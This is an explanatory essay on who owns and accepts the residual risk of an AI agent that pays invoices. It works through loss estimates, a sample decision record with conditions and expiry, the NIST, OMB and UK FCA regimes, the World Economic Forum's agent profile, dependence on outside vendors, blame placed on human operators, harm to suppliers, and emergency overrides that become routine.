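An assessor can report that a claim no longer has support, but somebody else has to decide whether the agent keeps paying invoices in the meantime. ISO 31073, the international vocabulary for risk management, defines the risk owner as the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". Managing a risk includes deciding whether to accept the risk that remains once the controls are working. At the invoice firm, the risk owner is the finance director, who sets the agent's limits and answers to the board for its losses. A committee could also own the risk under this definition, but a named person is usually better, because each member of a committee can assume that another has read the evidence.

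Three other people have duties that are easy to confuse with the finance director's. The head of accounts payable owns the control on large payments and must keep it working. The IT manager owns the system and must keep the dispatcher running and secure. The internal auditor assesses the evidence and reports on it but, to stay independent, must let others decide whether to accept the risk.

The role fails if accountability and authority are separated. Suppose the firm holds the head of accounts payable responsible for wrong payments, but only the finance director can lower the £7,500 threshold or hire another reviewer. The head of accounts payable can foresee losses but do little except complain. Now suppose the IT manager can raise the hourly cap on payments, and other managers judge IT by how quickly suppliers are paid. The IT manager isn't held responsible for wrong payments, so will probably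 raise the cap at the end of every busy month.

### What the owner receives

The finance director needs to know what the auditor tested, what the verdicts were, what nobody has tested, and how much the firm could lose. A summary about the payment agent, dated 10 April, might look like this.

| Claim | The auditor's finding | What it means for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment above £7,500 in March had prior approval | Supported by the bank statement and the approvals log | The control operated that month |
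| Reviewers catch 80% of wrong payments | A reviewer caught 16 of 20 planted errors, so the true rate could be as low as 56% | At 56%, the expected loss is £6,260 a month |
| One large payment in 1,000 is wrong before review | One error in 1,200 payments, so the true rate could be almost four in 1,000 | At four in 1,000, the expected loss is £7,700 a month |
| Staff can stop the agent within two hours | Not tested | The maximum loss from a common fault is an estimate |
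| The agent is not deceived by new kinds of forged invoice | Not tested | The possible loss is unknown |

A busy manager would most like to leave out the last two rows. Officials signed off the Nimrod safety case with such matters still open, so untested matters should be listed on the page that the risk owner signs.

If errors are independent, and the firm recovers none of the money, the expected loss after review of the large payments is:

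£1,800 (small) + £2,700 (middle) + £800 (large) = £5,300 a month

These are averages, and the last one is misleading by itself. In about four years out of five, no wrong large payment will get past the reviewer. In the other year, the firm will lose £40,000 or more. A finance director who budgets £800 a month for such losses will probably either spend none of it in a given year or overspend badly.

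The sum also leaves out a fault that affects many payments at once. The hourly cap and a stop within two hours limit the loss from such a fault to £120,000. The owner should see this figure separately, because adding its small monthly average to the £5,300 would hide how large the loss could be.

Pounds are often the wrong unit for measuring the risk of decisions about people. The owner of a benefits system needs to know how many eligible people it may refuse, how long they would go without money, and how many would manage to appeal.

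### Five options

The owner can accept the risk, reduce it, restrict what the agent may do, transfer part of the loss to someone else, or stop the agent.

| Option | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Keep the present controls | An expected loss of £5,300 a month, plus the chance of a common fault |
| Reduce | Review the 900 middle payments as a batch, for £60 | Saves £675 a month if it prevents a quarter of their losses |
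| Restrict | Let the agent pay only suppliers the firm has paid before | Blocks payments to invented suppliers, but staff have to pay the genuine new ones |
| Transfer | Insure each loss above the first £10,000 | Covers about £710 a month of expected loss |
| Stop | Have staff make all the payments | Depends on how often staff make mistakes |

An insurer would charge more than £710 a month, since it has its own costs and would doubt the firm's estimates. The policy might still be worth buying if one loss of £120,000 would leave the firm short of cash. It would not change who is accountable to the board or help a supplier who went unpaid.

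Stopping the agent also carries a residual risk. If staff got two payments in 1,000 wrong, and reviewers still checked the large ones, the expected loss would double to £10,600 a month. The firm should measure the error rate of the process it would go back to. Stopping is easier to justify when the possible harm is severe and nobody can estimate its likelihood, or when the agent has no lawful authority to act. A risk owner cannot supply that authority by accepting the risk, as the Robodebt case shows.

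### A decision for the payment agent

Suppose the board lets the finance director accept expected losses of up to £8,000 a month and a single loss of up to £150,000. Anything larger goes to the board. The finance director's decision could then fit on half a page:

> **Decision, 10 April 2026.** The invoice agent may continue to pay approved suppliers. The finance director accepts an expected loss of £5,300 a month from separate errors, and a possible loss of £120,000 from a common fault. Nobody has yet tested whether staff can stop the agent within two hours, or how it handles new kinds of forgery. **Conditions.** A reviewer approves every payment above £7,500. The dispatcher limits unreviewed payments to £60,000 in any 60 minutes and sends nothing outside working hours. The head of accounts payable will test the stop by 30 April. **Expiry and review.** This decision ends on 30 September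 2026. The finance director will review it at once if the vendor changes the model, if the stop takes longer than two hours, or if two wrong payments above £7,500 go out within 12 months.

The cap is a condition of the acceptance because the finance director has no authority to accept a loss of £1.8 million. If somebody removes the cap, the acceptance lapses. The test of the stop also matters, because if the stop takes three hours, the possible loss rises to £180,000 and the decision belongs to the board.

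The last trigger is set at two wrong payments because one would be weak evidence that the expected rates are wrong. At those rates, the chance of two or more in a year is about 2.5%, so a second would suggest that the agent makes more errors, or the reviewers catch fewer, than the finance director assumed. If the error rate and the catch rate were both at the bad end of the auditor's ranges, the expected loss would be £11,540 a month, above the finance director's limit. A more cautious board might ask to see the decision for that reason alone.

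When the vendor replaces the model in May, the finance director has to decide again, even though the existing decision was not due to expire for more than four months. A refusal should also be recorded, with its reasons, because the next finance director may receive the same request.

### Three regimes in use

US federal agencies already make decisions of this kind about their computer systems. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-37, 2018). A senior executive called the authorising official receives the system's security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official then authorises the system or refuses. An authorisation states its conditions, either an end date or a review schedule, and the events that would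 prompt an earlier review. Staff can prepare all the documents, but the official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk to them.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, such as testing before launch, and an agency that does not apply them has to stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer has to base this finding on an assessment of that system in its context, keep a central list of waivers, and report each one to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary with its reasons. At the invoice firm, a waiver would let staff send some large payments without review.

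Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named individuals at financial firms answer for defined areas of the business and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps (PA Consulting, *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far*). They may delegate or outsource the work if they oversee it effectively and understand the risks. The Financial Conduct Authority applied this to agents on 24 November 2026, when it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build a system or buy it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

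| | NIST authorising official | OMB waiver | UK senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | Whether a system may run | Whether a system may run without a required safeguard | How to run an area of the business, including its AI |
| When the decision ends | On a set date, or after a continuing review | When the officer revokes it | No end date, because the duty comes with the job |
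| Who outside can check it | Mostly nobody, unless there is an inquiry | OMB and the public | The regulator |

NIST's procedure produces the clearest record, and the finance director's decision above follows its form. But the official authorises a whole system, so one authorisation would cover both a £200 payment and a £40,000 one unless its conditions distinguished between them. OMB's waivers are more visible to the public, but the published reasons for them can still be poor.

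The UK regime gives managers the strongest personal reason to ask questions but the least guidance on when they have asked enough. According to Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, the FCA's David Geale has said that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. In January a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expects from managers. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that these findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. The November guidance is more specific about what managers should understand, but Albu's account of it includes no measure of how much testing is enough.

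None of this binds the invoice firm's finance director, because the firm is not a financial firm, but it does bind the firm's bank. The FCA has asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs at all, and what liabilities they would take on. They also have to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, and what it has permission to do. The bank may therefore ask the finance director for the same grant and limits that an assessor would want to see.

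### The World Economic Forum's model

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, sets out a procedure designed for AI agents. Its central document is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which records what an agent may do in one workflow. A firm that used the same agent for invoices and customer refunds would need two profiles.

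The profile's seven sections run from the agent's purpose and authority to its controls, test evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. The firm must complete some sections before it builds the controls and others before the agent goes live. An "accountable risk owner" approves the first delegation of authority and every later expansion.

The most useful part is the promotion gate, a threshold of evidence that the firm sets before anyone asks to give the agent more authority. Suppose the finance director might one day raise the review threshold from £7,500 to £10,000. By the firm's own calculation, that makes sense only if fewer than 0.75 payments in 1,000 are wrong:

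£6 ÷ (0.8 × £10,000) = 0.00075

Writing this down in April makes it harder to argue in December that a slightly worse result is good enough.

The playbook is less convincing on how to divide accountability. It makes the deployment owner accountable for the agent's results in the workflow, while the risk owner approves the agent's authority. If these are different people, neither clearly has both the accountability and the authority in ISO's definition. The deployment owner may push for a wider limit because they benefit from it, while a risk owner who gets no credit for faster payments has reason to refuse. The World Economic Forum does tell organisations to decide in advance how to handle disagreements between the risk owner and the person running the agent. A firm of this size could avoid the problem by giving both roles to the finance director and having the auditor challenge the director's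 decisions. The playbook draws on workshops, interviews and working group meetings, so it reflects practitioners' recommendations more than measured results.

### What an owner can know about a bought-in agent

The finance director is deciding about a model that another company built and can change. Most owners in British finance are in a similar position, according to *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of the sector by the Bank of England and the FCA. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the survey's main figures in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier.

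About 100 regulated firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they assessed themselves, so the true level of understanding may be lower. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because of third-party models. Around 140 firms told the FCA something similar in 2025. According to MLex's (2026) summary of the FCA's findings, firms struggled to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fitted their own risk frameworks.

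A supplier's assurance may be true, but the supplier has the most to gain from a favourable answer, so a risk owner should treat it as a claim to test. The firm can run its tests with old invoices and planted forgeries without knowing how the model works. Those tests cannot show that the vendor is about to change the model. If the vendor refuses to promise notice of changes, the finance director can still restrict the agent to amounts the firm could afford to lose.

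Many risk owners seem to have already chosen to restrict AI agents. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year.

Dependence on the same suppliers creates a risk that no single owner can see. Firms reported that three companies accounted for 79% of their cloud and computing relationships, and the World Economic Forum warns that one weakness in a shared model can affect all of an organisation's agents at once. Suppose the invoice firm ran five agents on the same model, and a different manager accepted a possible loss of £120,000 on each. Each loss would be within a £150,000 limit, but one faulty update to the model could cost the firm £600,000. The board has to own that combined risk, because none of the five managers has the authority to accept it.

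### The owner as scapegoat

Naming one person makes it easy to blame that person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human with limited control in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. After the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, one of Elish's cases, much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel had misled them by showing that a valve had received the signal to close, although the valve was stuck open.

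The reviewer is the most exposed person at the invoice firm, seeing one wrong payment in every thousand and putting their name on the approval. A proper risk owner gives the reviewer some protection. The finance director has accepted in writing that reviewers will miss about a fifth of the errors, so one missed error is expected and does not by itself show negligence. The record also protects the finance director, because it shows what the auditor had and had not tested. Similarly, under the UK's standard of reasonable steps, managers are judged on how they acted and are not punished for every bad outcome.

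This protection depends on the owner being able to refuse. A finance director may have the formal power to stop the agent, yet know that the chief executive has already dismissed the staff who used to pay the invoices. Elish's criticism applies fully to such an owner. A board can check by asking what stopping the agent would take and how long it could stay off before suppliers went unpaid. If nobody knows, the finance director's power to stop it is mainly formal.

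### Risks that fall on other people

The £5,300 covers only the firm's own losses. When the agent pays the wrong account, a supplier also goes without money until somebody corrects the error. When the dispatcher refuses a genuine invoice, the firm loses nothing at first and the supplier bears the whole cost. Interest at 12% a year on £40,000 paid 30 days late comes to about £395, which is little help to a small company that has missed its payroll.

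The problem is much more serious in government, where the people who accept a risk seldom bear it. The officials who approved Robodebt did not receive the false debts. Recording a decision, however carefully, does not give an official the right to accept such harm on someone else's behalf.

Requiring consent from everyone affected would be impractical, because the firm has thousands of invoices and a benefits agency may have millions of claimants. A more workable rule is that an owner can accept losses to the organisation but must keep harm to outsiders within limits that someone else sets. For example, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Publishing waivers also helps, because people cannot object to ones they don't know about. The invoice firm could report late and refused payments to the board as a separate figure, and give suppliers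 a contact who can release a payment the same day. This does not fully answer the objection, because the firm still decides how much lateness is tolerable.

### Overrides that become routine

Every strict control needs a way around it for emergencies. If the approvals system fails on the day a supplier threatens to stop deliveries, the finance director may have to let a payment through without the usual check. But people may start using the emergency route just because it is quicker.

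Hospitals have long dealt with exceptions to access rules, because a doctor may need the records of an unconscious patient who is not assigned to them. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital system with such an exception. Staff used it so often that it was no longer exceptional, and the logs had too many entries to audit for misuse.

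Urgent payments at the invoice firm carry a higher fraud risk than average, because fraudsters often claim urgency to get past checks. At the average fraud rate, an override that skips the review of one £40,000 payment saves £6 and adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.001 × £40,000, or £32. If one urgent request in 50 were fraudulent, the expected loss would be £640. An override should therefore replace the usual check with a different one, such as a call to the supplier on a number the firm already holds.

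The finance director can also limit each override to one exact payment, have the dispatcher end it automatically within hours, and require someone other than the requester to review it the next day. One or two overrides a year are probably real emergencies. If there are ten a month, either staff are avoiding the control or it is blocking payments the firm needs to make, and the finance director has to find out which and enforce the rule or change it.
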